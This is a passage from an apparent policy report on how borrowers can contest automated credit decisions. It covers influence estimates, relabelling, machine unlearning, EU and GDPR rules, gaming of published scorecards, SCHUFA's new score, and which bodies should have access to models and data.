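For example, a model with a single weight, the log-odds of repaying, predicts 0.62 for all 200 borrowers like Ben. A defaulter's outcome is 0, so the prediction is off by 0.62. Dividing this error by a measure of how strongly the whole dataset constrains the weight, here 200 × 0.62 × 0.38 = 47.1, gives 0.0132. This is the estimated change in the weight if the defaulter is removed. Multiplying it by the prediction's sensitivity to the weight, 0.62 × 0.38 = 0.236, gives a change of 0.0031 in the prediction. The estimate for Ben rises from 62% to 62.31%, and retraining the model without the defaulter gives the same figure, 124 out of 199.

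### The smallest set that flips a decision

Yang, Jain and Wallace (2023), in *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed*, used these estimates to search for the smallest set of training records whose removal would reverse a decision. They proposed that someone could contest the decision by showing that the records in this set are wrong or irrelevant.

Their simpler algorithm sorts the records by estimated influence and adds them to the set one at a time until the sum of their effects moves the prediction across the threshold. For Ben, each removed defaulter adds an estimated 0.0031, so the algorithm would select 59 records for removal. Removing 45 is enough, since 124 out of 155 is 80%. The simple sum overestimates the number needed because each removal leaves fewer records, so the next one has a larger effect. A second version of the algorithm provisionally removes the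 set, estimates the influences again and looks for a smaller set within it. On film reviews, this reduced the average set from 247 records to 151, out of 6,920.

The tests covered five text-classification tasks, such as judging whether a review was positive. All used logistic regression, the same kind of model as Ana's scorecard. The second algorithm found a set of records for 99% of tweets in one version of the test but for only about 10% of student essays. When it found a set, removing those records and retraining the model usually reversed the prediction. In one case, the model had misjudged a favourable review that mentioned sex and drugs because of a single unfavourable training review that also mentioned them.

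In *Relabeling Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction*, Yang, Xu and Yu (2023) changed labels instead of removing records, using data that included 21,120 loan records. Relabelling usually takes fewer records, as it does for Ben, who needs 36 corrections or 45 removals. In the loan data, it took an average of 67 relabelled records, compared with 440 removed. The algorithm found a set of records to relabel for 61% of the loan decisions. Retraining reversed 49% of all the loan decisions, so the method would not have worked for about half of applicants.

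### Influential records are not necessarily wrong

A small set does not show that anything in the data is false, even if it seems to show that the decision was fragile. All 76 defaulters like Ben have the same influence on his estimate, so any 36 of them form a smallest set, and the algorithm would list just one of these sets. Yang, Jain and Wallace acknowledge that several different sets may exist and that a person has to judge whether the records in them are wrong.

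The loan experiment shows that reviewers would still have to separate wrong labels from right ones. Yang, Xu and Yu reversed 30% of the training labels and looked for the records behind the resulting mistakes. In the loan data, the average relabelling set contained 11.6 wrong labels and 22.9 right ones, so about 34% were wrong, barely more than the 30% expected from picking records at random. The older removal methods returned larger sets, but more than 60% of the labels in them were wrong. Yang, Xu and Yu prefer relabelling because it gives reviewers fewer records to check, but this is a doubtful advantage if most of those records are labelled correctly. Relabelling did much better on the hate speech data, where 87% of the labels in the set were wrong.

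Their method was more useful for finding a systematic fault. They gave 40% of borrowers an arbitrary tag and marked 90% of the good borrowers with that tag as defaulters. When the model then misjudged people with the tag, 60% of the records in those people's sets came from the falsified group, compared with 23% for other misjudged people. The method suits auditors better than customers, because an auditor who saw the same kind of borrower in many sets would have a strong lead, while a customer with one set would not see the pattern. Having an auditor examine the sets also means the lender doesn't have to show Ben other people's loans.

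Many lenders use boosted trees, which add up hundreds of small decision trees. Estimates of a record's influence are less reliable for these models, because removing one record can change how a tree splits the data, which then changes every later tree. Most fast methods assume that the trees keep their shape. Brophy, Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Adapting and Evaluating Influence-Estimation Methods for Gradient-Boosted Decision Trees*, compared eight methods on 22 datasets. Leave-one-out retraining, which is slow but exact, reliably found the single most influential record, as it must by definition, but was poor at finding the most influential set. Methods that assumed fixed trees were better at finding that set. An auditor looking for a systematic fault needs to find a set, so leave-one-out retraining may be the wrong method to use.

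*Tabular foundation models*, a newer kind of model, come already trained and take the lender's past loans as input each time they make a prediction, so those records never change the model's weights. Standard influence functions measure effects on weights and cannot be applied directly. Benihaddadene and colleagues instead fit a simple linear model to the larger model's internal representation of each record and calculate influences on that. The resulting rankings agreed well with leave-one-out results on one model (a correlation of 0.79) and moderately on another (0.67). The calculation took under three seconds, but they tested it with at most 4,096 past records, far fewer than a large lender has.

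### What has to happen after a correction

Correcting a label in a database does not by itself change any decision. A tabular foundation model uses the corrected record in its next prediction, but any other model keeps its old weights until the lender retrains it.

Retraining a scorecard with four weights takes seconds, but retraining a large model can be slow and expensive. Researchers have therefore developed *machine unlearning*, which adjusts an existing model to resemble one trained without the record. *Algorithms that Approximate Data Removal* (2022) does this for models such as logistic regression by calculating a correction to the weights, much like the 0.0132 above. *Making AI Forget You* (2019) gives one definition of success, under which the probability that unlearning produces a model in any given set is at most a fixed multiple of the probability that retraining without the record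 does. Because this limit applies to the procedure, a customer could not tell from the adjusted weights alone whether the lender had met it.

The lender then has to test the new model, and its test data probably contain the same fault. If the software mislabelled refinanced loans in both sets of data, a corrected model that predicts 82% for people like Ben will seem far too optimistic when tested against labels that still show 62%. A lender that corrected only the training data could therefore reject the better model.

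Retraining also affects people who never complained. Ben could reach 0.802, just above the required 0.80, by clearing his card balances. But if the lender erased the records of nine of the 630 borrowers who repaid despite a collection and retrained the model, the weight on collections would become about 0.014 more severe, and Ben would fall just short even after clearing his balances. *On the Trade-Off between Actionable Explanations and the Right to be Forgotten* (2022) gives an algorithm that finds the deletions that would invalidate the most advice about how to qualify. A lender could protect customers by honouring its advice for a stated period, even if the weights change.

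Correcting training data does not automatically reopen past refusals. In the EU, Britain and Colorado, the customer has to request a review, and she is unlikely to do so over a labelling fault she has never heard of. The lender, which alone knows about the fault, can run its old refusals through the corrected model and write to the people whose result changes, as it should after a mistaken change to a weight. It makes sense to start with recent refusals, because someone refused four years ago may no longer want the loan and her circumstances will have changed.

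### Article 10 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act has the most direct legal rule on the quality of training data. Article 10 requires developers of high-risk systems to use training, validation and test data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete". They must also examine the data for biases and gaps, and manage how they collect, label and clean it. The Act treats credit scoring as high-risk, but Leaseurope, a trade body for leasing companies, notes an exception for systems that detect financial fraud. If a fraud filter blocked an application before it reached the scorecard, Article 10 might not cover the filter's data.

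Article 10 seems to cover the faults described above. A definition of "defaulted" that includes refinancing is an error, and a dataset without refused applicants does not represent the people who apply. But no lender can have complete data on loans it never made, so how Article 10 applies depends heavily on what "possible" means. A regulator could reasonably expect a lender to measure the gap, test its model on some randomly approved loans where the law allows, and stop quoting accuracy figures based only on accepted borrowers.

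Finding bias sometimes requires sensitive data, since a lender that does not know its borrowers' ethnic origin can't tell whether it has too few records for one group. The EU AI Act already allowed some use of such data to detect bias, and the amendments of July 2026 extended the legal basis for it, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

The duties on credit scoring start in December 2027 and may not apply to models already in use. Article 10 gives customers no right to inspect the data, but Article 74 gives the authorities that supervise high-risk systems access to training, validation and test data where they need it. These authorities, unlike borrowers, could therefore search the data for systematic faults.

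### Does the right to erasure reach a model?

The GDPR lets Ana have false data about her corrected, and Article 17 lets her have her data erased in some circumstances, such as when a company no longer needs it. These rights cover her record in a training set if the lender can still identify her. A lender that labels refused applicants by guesswork may have marked her as a defaulter even though she never had a loan, and she could argue that this is false.

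It is much less clear whether a correction or erasure must also be applied to the trained model. *Faults and Pitfalls in Implementing the Right to be Forgotten* (2026) notes that Article 17 does not specify how deep a deletion must go. In two cases that did not involve trained models, French regulators fined the retailer Brico Privé €500,000 for deactivating accounts but keeping the data, and Swedish regulators fined Google €7 million for going too far by telling websites about the links it had removed.

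In a December 2024 opinion, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, said that a model is anonymous only if the chance of extracting personal data from it is insignificant. The Board also accepted that authorities may order a company to erase a model it developed unlawfully. By the anonymity test, the four weights of a scorecard trained on many thousands of loans are surely anonymous, so Ana could not demand that the lender retrain it. Retraining without her record would hardly change it anyway. This reasoning does not apply to a tabular foundation model that keeps past loans at hand, because the lender still stores and uses the records themselves.

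### Orders to delete a model

The US Federal Trade Commission has gone further and made companies delete models. In 2021 it required this of Everalbum, a photo app that had trained face recognition on its users' pictures. *Real Risks of Fake Data* (2024) lists later cases against Amazon's Ring cameras, the pharmacy chain Rite Aid and Kurbo, a weight-loss app. It explains that the threat of losing a valuable model deters companies more than a relatively small fine does. *Position* (2026) similarly argues that a company that has to delete only the raw data keeps most of what it gained by taking it.

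None of these was a lender's scorecard, and the main complaint in most of them was that the company had misled people or collected data without proper consent. A lender whose loan data is mislabelled has usually collected it lawfully. Deleting its model would stop further wrong refusals, but the people already refused would still have no loan, and a new model trained on the same labels would make the same mistakes. An order to correct the labels, retrain the model and review past refusals would help Ben much more.

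### Records that make corrections possible

A reviewer can't do any of this unless the lender knows which data produced which model, and that knowledge can disappear quickly. When Bücker tried to reproduce the 2013 study of the German bank, which he had co-authored, he needed three data-preparation conventions that nobody could have inferred from the published article. He recovered them from the original scripts. He also found two old errors that no one would have found without the scripts, one in how the researchers had recoded applicants' ages and one in a duration recorded differently in the files for accepted and refused applicants. Neither error changed his conclusions.

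The LendingClub files are easy to misread in the same way. According to *Hidden Tails*, the amount on a refused application is what the person asked for, while the amount on an issued loan may be lower because the lender reduced it. The file of refused applications also gives the day of application, while the file of issued loans gives the month of funding. Someone who combined the files without knowing this could conclude that people who ask for more are more likely to be refused, when part of the difference in amounts comes only from how the lender recorded them.

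A lender would need to keep at least the following:

| Record | What a reviewer can do with it |
|---|---|
| A fixed copy of each training set, linked to the model it produced | Find the data behind the weight that counted against Ben |
| The source and date of every entry | Trace a false debt to the collector that reported it, and find its other reports |
| A written definition of each label, with dates of any change | See whether "defaulted" includes refinancing or late payment in full |
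| The scripts that cleaned and combined the data, and a list of excluded records | Repeat the training and check what the lender left out |
| A mark on every guessed outcome | Separate real defaults from assumptions about refused applicants |
| A log of corrections and deletions | Retrain with and without a change and compare the decisions |

The source of each entry is probably the most useful to someone like Ana. If the collector that invented her debt also reported on 300 past borrowers in the training data, the lender can check whether those debts were real. Her complaint could then help uncover errors that affect other people.

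Keeping old copies of the training data conflicts with erasure. A lender that deletes a borrower's record from every version can no longer reproduce exactly the model that refused Ben. The GDPR lets companies keep data they need for legal claims, so the lender could remove the record from the set it uses for new models and lock the old copy away until the time for challenging the old decisions has passed. The weights take up almost no space and, in a scorecard, identify nobody, so the lender has no good reason to delete them.

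## What are the risks of opening models and data, and who should hold the access?

A lender that keeps its weights and training data still has to decide who may see them. Lenders worry that applicants would game an open model, that competitors would copy it, and that the training data would expose other people's private information. These worries are partly justified, but some matter much less if someone other than the customer gets access.

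### Gaming

Ben can reach the lender's threshold by clearing his card balances. If he pays them off from his wages and keeps them low, he is probably a better risk than before. But he could instead borrow the money from his brother for a week, apply for the loan, and run the balances up again to pay his brother back. The scorecard would give him 0.802 either way. If he borrowed the money, his real chance of repaying the loan would still be about 0.62, and the lender should expect to lose about 440. This is *gaming*, changing what a model measures without changing what it is supposed to predict.

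The best evidence on the effects of gaming comes from Kenya, where 27% of adults had a loan from a digital credit lender at the time of the research. These lenders score people by how they use their phones. In *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) built an app that collected similar data from 1,557 people in Nairobi. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so they paid people according to what the app predicted about them. For example, a participant could earn up to 1,000 shillings (roughly $10) if the app predicted that she had a high income.

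The experiment had three stages. In some weeks, participants got a fixed payment whatever they did, which showed how they normally used their phones. In others, they earned money for one randomly chosen behaviour, such as 12 shillings for every incoming call, which showed how hard each behaviour was to fake. Finally, the researchers paid them according to a prediction and randomly varied whether they could see the rule behind it. According to the 2026 appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, those who could see the rule got the formula in plain words, along with sliders for trying out different behaviour.

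Disclosing a standard rule made its predictions 23% less accurate, compared with 9.3% for a rule designed to withstand manipulation. Both figures are uncertain, and the second could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 18%.

The second rule puts less weight on behaviour that is easy to fake. The researchers assume that the cost of faking grows with the square of the change, so that the best amount of faking is:

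**Change in behaviour = weight on the behaviour ÷ cost of changing it**

High earners sent fewer texts, so the standard income rule deducted 0.395 cents for each text sent. An earlier version of the paper, *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), puts the cost of changing this behaviour at 0.035 on the same scale. A typical participant would therefore send about 11 fewer texts a week. The robust rule cut the deduction to 0.107 cents, so the participant would send only three fewer. It left the weight on outgoing calls almost unchanged, because calls are harder to fake.

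Gaming does damage because some people are better at it than others. If everyone sent 11 fewer texts, nobody's ranking would change and the lender could adjust the constant in its formula. But in the 2020 estimates, a participant at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found gaming 2.5 times as easy as one at the 10th. An open model can therefore disadvantage honest applicants as well as the lender.

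The 23% is hard to apply to a real lender because nobody in the experiment borrowed or repaid anything. The rules were also weak to begin with, since phone use explained only about 2% of the variation in income. The researchers told participants how they might change each behaviour, which probably increased gaming, but a loan someone badly needs would be a stronger incentive than a few dollars. A scorecard that uses payslips and credit files would be harder to game than one that counts texts.

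Keeping a model secret does not reliably prevent gaming either. Björkegren and colleagues cite a news report about a fraudster who used 30 SIM cards to work out a digital lender's secret rules over several months, then took $30,000 in a day. Lenders often retrain their models when people learn to game them, but this can fail too. In one of their simulations, the weight on the behaviour that was easiest to fake swung between about 3 and about 0 each time the model was retrained, and the predictions were poor every time.

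Without hiding anything, the lender can stop Ben's trick by using his average balance over the past six months. A week's loan from his brother would then barely help him, but keeping his balance lower for six months would help.

### SCHUFA publishes its points

SCHUFA, the German credit bureau whose scoring led to the 2023 judgment, now offers a national test of openness. It introduced a score with published criteria on 17 March 2026 (BBVA, *The new SCHUFA score*). The score uses twelve criteria, down from about 100, according to mobiFlip's *Neuer Schufa-Score* (2026), and each is worth a number of points (Biallo, 2026). Fiedler's *Neuer SCHUFA-Score* (2026) reports that people can see the criteria in an app or online and calculate their own scores.

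A customer can therefore check the arithmetic and see where she lost points, which CK in Vienna could not do. If one of the twelve values is wrong, she knows which record to dispute.

Critics say the openness is incomplete. IT Finanzmagazin's *Transparenzoffensive in Gefahr* (2026) reports, citing the broadcaster NDR and the newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung, that banks can also buy a separate mortgage score with different features and weights. Business customers can get further information from a pool of up to 40 items, such as the number of loans a person has. The magazine accepts that a €500,000 mortgage needs a different assessment from a €5,000 loan, but objects that consumers see one score while the bank may be using something else. SCHUFA denies that it lacks transparency, according to dpa-AFX's *Schufa verteidigt neuen Score gegen Kritik an Intransparenz* (2026).

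Many companies have not switched to the published score. SCHUFA says that about 25% of the companies that used its older industry scores now use the new one, including eight of its 100 largest score customers. It expects the overall share to reach about 50% by the end of 2026. A refused applicant could therefore calculate her published score correctly and still not have the score the company used. Since 20 November, SCHUFA has also had to disclose what influences its score most, as Schaaf (2026) notes in *Schufa*.

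The most detailed criticism comes from *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report by the federation of German consumer organisations (vzbv). It analyses cases that people brought to advice centres between March and May. Some had asked SCHUFA why their score had changed and received only general explanations. Others objected to the criteria. One man with more than €300,000 in available funds and no debts felt that the score harmed him. The advice centres selected striking cases, so the report cannot show how common these problems are.

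Some of these complaints are possible only because SCHUFA published the criteria. People can now see that moving house or changing banks may lower their score, and can ask how either relates to paying bills. In the British experiment, showing people a model's rule made them less likely to question it. The German complaints suggest that some people question a published rule when they have a stake in it, although people who accepted the rule would not have gone to an advice centre.

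It is too early to know whether publication has made the score less accurate, because most loans take longer than nine months to go bad. The criteria that people complained about would be fairly hard to game, since nobody can quickly acquire a 15-year-old credit card or a long history at one address. But young people cannot have these things either. According to Biallo, SCHUFA says it does not use age, yet the age of someone's oldest card is bound to be related to their own age. A 22-year-old told an advice centre that the score treated things that are normal at his age as risks. Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Kreditverträge* reports that the consumer advice centre considers younger people's complaints only partly justified.

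SCHUFA also wants people to be able to influence their scores, which is one of four principles PwC Legal lists. This conflicts with making scores hard to game, because the criteria that best resist gaming help Ben the least. If Ben can improve a criterion in a month, it is useful to him as recourse, but someone whose finances have not changed may be able to improve it just as fast.

People can also waste money for the sake of a score without deceiving anyone. Some consumers told advice centres that they felt unable to switch to a cheaper provider because they might lose points. A customer who stays with an expensive bank for this reason is worse off, and the lender learns nothing about whether she will repay. The 2020 paper on Kenya points out that a company interested only in accuracy may not mind if people go to such trouble.

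### Copying

A competitor can copy a large model without having its exact weights by sending in thousands of invented applications, recording the scores and training its own model to imitate them. The copy would be useful even if it made some mistakes.

Stewart's limit of 50 what-if queries per refused customer would not stop a company from recruiting 1,000 of these customers and pooling their 50,000 answers. The lender could reduce this risk by returning only "approved" or "refused", because each answer would then reveal far less about the weights. Ana would still learn from a single query that the collection was decisive. Ben would lose more, because he wants to know how close he is to the threshold.

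Letting people copy the model also makes it easier to game. A fraudster with a copy can test as many invented applications as they like without the lender noticing, whereas queries to the lender's own system leave a record. The lender can search that record for people who seem to be probing the model rather than checking their own case.

How much a company loses when its scoring model is copied depends on whether its advantage comes from the model or the data. SCHUFA has disclosed the points in its main score but can still sell it, because a competitor with the formula would also need SCHUFA's data on about 68 million people. A software vendor that scores applicants from files anyone can buy could lose more by disclosing its model's weights.

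An investment firm has a further reason for secrecy, because traders who know that a robo-adviser will buy 10 million worth of a fund on Friday can buy first and push up the price. A rise of 0.1% would cost the clients 10,000. But Clara can dispute last year's purchases without knowing the firm's upcoming trades. The firm could publish its forecasts and rules after a delay, or show them to her only when she complains. Gaming is also less of a worry here, since a client who misstates her risk tolerance mainly harms herself.

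### Other people's records

A customer who inspects training data sees other people's loan records. Deleting names does not fully protect those people, because a combination of income, loan amount and date can identify someone to a neighbour or a former spouse. Explanations can also identify people, since a lender that justifies a refusal by describing a similar borrower who defaulted might be describing someone the applicant knows.

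Even a percentage can leak information. The lender bases its estimate for Ben on 200 past borrowers, 124 of whom repaid. Carl, one of the 200, has his record erased, and his neighbour knows this. The neighbour can tell that Carl defaulted if the estimate rises from 62.00% to 62.31%, or that he repaid if it falls to 61.81%.

A limit on queries would not protect Carl, because the neighbour needs only two. Rounding the estimates would, since both new figures round to 62%. But in a group of 20 borrowers, 12 of whom repaid, erasing one record would change the estimate from 60% to either 63% or 58%, so the rounded estimate would still reveal whether that borrower repaid.

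The lender could instead add random noise to the figures it releases. If the noise typically changed the number who repaid by three, it would move the repayment rate by 1.5 percentage points in a group of 200 and by 15 in a group of 20. The noise that protects people in small groups therefore makes it hard to check whether the lender is treating those groups correctly. That check requires the exact records, and it makes more sense to give them to a few people with a duty of confidentiality than to every refused applicant.

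Publishing the weights can also expose borrowers if a model is large enough to memorise unusual records, which a four-weight scorecard is not.

### Malicious edits

Letting customers write to training data would be much more dangerous than letting them read it. Someone who wanted loans for people like Ben could add invented borrowers recorded as having repaid. Raising the repayment rate to 80% would take 180 false records in the group of 200, where 62% repaid, but only 20 in the group of 20, where 12 repaid. Small groups are therefore the easiest to corrupt, although they also have the most to gain from honest corrections.

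False records can corrupt a complicated model more selectively. If the records all shared an unusual detail, such as a particular loan amount, the model might learn to approve anyone who asked for that amount. Its accuracy on ordinary applicants would hardly change, so a routine test might not detect the fault. A four-weight scorecard is too simple to learn such an exception unless someone adds a feature for it.

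None of this is a reason to refuse corrections. Ana can propose a change with evidence, and staff can check it and enter it under the same controls as any other change. But the cost of the evidence matters. One man told a German advice centre that SCHUFA would correct the age of his address only if he supplied a registration certificate, which he would have to pay for. He also wanted to know where SCHUFA had got the wrong date, and received no answer.

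The debt collector can already, in effect, add to Ana's file, since the bureau put the collector's report there without asking her. If bureaus required a contract or a court judgment before accepting an entry, fewer customers would need to get entries removed. It seems odd to worry about false data from applicants while accepting unproved data from companies with a financial interest in reporting it.

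### Who pays for a changed weight?

Changing the weight on collections, unlike deleting Ana's false debt, affects people who have never complained. If the old weight was right and the change brings in 100 borrowers like Ben, the lender should expect to lose about 44,000 on them. If it recovers this from 1,000 other borrowers, each pays 44 more. It could also raise its approval threshold and refuse some people it would otherwise have approved.

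If the old weight was wrong, the same argument supports Ben, because the lender's mistake has been harming people like him. The harm to third parties is therefore a reason to test a new weight before using it, not to keep an old one.

SCHUFA's changeover shows how a change intended to benefit people can hurt some of them. vzbv describes consumers whose ratings fell from the top categories to "good" or lower under the new score, although their finances had not changed. One said that the old system had raised his rating and the new one had sharply lowered it a day later. The two scores are not directly comparable, so a lower rating does not prove that anyone is less likely to get credit. But SCHUFA had to simplify its score so that people could calculate it, and a formula with twelve criteria cannot rank everyone as the old formula with 100 criteria did.

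Supervisors also have reason to want stable models, because a bank that changes how it measures risk may change how much capital it needs, and nobody can judge a model's record if its weights change every month. SCHUFA says banks can generally adopt its new score only after notifying their supervisor and getting approval. This requirement limits how fast a successful challenge to a weight can take effect, though it need not delay individual corrections or overrides. A lender that finds a serious fault can stop automatic refusals for the affected group and have staff decide those cases until the new weights are ready.

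### Who should hold the access?

Customers do not have to do all the inspecting themselves. Seven kinds of people or organisation could hold some of the access, with different powers:

| Holder | What it could see | What it could order changed | Working example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Her own data, published points and what-if results | False entries about herself | SCHUFA's published score |
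| Licensed representative | The same, for each client | Nothing, but it can make requests for the client | Firms licensed to read bank accounts with the customer's consent |
| Ombudsman | The file, score and reasons in a disputed case | The outcome of that case | Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service |
| Consumer body | Complaints and data that people donate | Nothing, unless it wins in court | OpenSCHUFA |
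| Auditor | Weights and training data, in confidence | Nothing, unless a contract or regulator requires the lender to act | The audit of 80,000 American personal loans |
| Supervisor | Anything it has the legal power to demand | The model, and in some cases past decisions | New York's Apple Card inquiry |
| Court | Whatever evidence the dispute requires | The decision, and what the company must disclose | The Austrian phone contract case |

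Customers know best whether information about them is correct, but they have little use for a million training records. A representative could help them choose what-if queries and collect the evidence. Britain and the EU already license firms to read people's bank accounts on their behalf, and similar licences could cover credit files and queries. But a representative paid for each dispute would be tempted to file hopeless ones. Credit bureaus might then dismiss legitimate disputes too, as may have happened in the United States.

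A representative with 1,000 clients could also pool their queries and copy the model. A licence could forbid pooling, but pooled queries might also reveal that a lender refuses everyone who refinanced a loan. One solution is to let representatives report suspicious patterns to a supervisor without keeping the combined answers.

An *ombudsman* suits Ana's case well. Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service is free for consumers, can ask the lender for documents, and can tell it to correct a credit file or pay compensation. Its decision binds the firm if the customer accepts it. Without an independent judge, companies decide which complaints about them are justified. SCHUFA said that 31% of individual queries in 2023 concerned negative entries, and that 15% of those complaints were justified and led to a correction, according to the German science news service idw. The true share could be higher,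 since SCHUFA judged the complaints itself. An ombudsman is less useful to Ben, because he is disputing a weight that applies to thousands of people, and ombudsmen generally leave lending policy to the lender.

*Consumer bodies* can see patterns that no single customer can, even without the lender's cooperation. In 2018, the campaign groups Open Knowledge Foundation Germany and AlgorithmWatch ran OpenSCHUFA, which asked people to request their files from the credit bureau SCHUFA and donate them. Journalists at Der Spiegel and the broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk analysed more than 2,000 of these files and found people with poor scores but no recorded payment problems. The volunteers were not representative, and the project did not recover SCHUFA's formula. It still put pressure on the bureau with little risk to privacy, because every donor had agreed to take part.

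An *auditor* with access to the lender's records can examine what the donated files could not show. But finding an error in a model does not give an auditor the power to correct it. If the lender chooses and pays the auditor, it can hire a more agreeable one next time. A supervisor could reduce this problem by appointing the auditor and charging the lender for the audit.

*Supervisors* can demand the weights and data, compare lenders, and order changes, so they are best placed to handle Ben's complaint about the −1.2. They are poor at correcting individual decisions, as the Apple Card inquiry showed. A supervisor responsible for bank safety may also care more about loans that go bad than about good borrowers who are refused loans.

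*Courts* can force a company to disclose what it has refused to show anyone else, and can examine trade secrets in confidence. Their main weakness is that they are slow. Hartmann (2026) points out in *Schufa* that when Germany's Federal Court of Justice was hearing a case about the SCHUFA score in October 2026, the new system had already been in force since March. A consumer may therefore win such a case after the formula she objected to has been replaced.

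The holders also need a way to pass cases to one another. If an ombudsman upholds ten complaints about debts reported by the same collector, it should tell the supervisor, because the collector's other entries may be in thousands of files and in the data used to train the next model. The supervisor can then order a search that no customer could have asked for, and the lender can write to the people affected.
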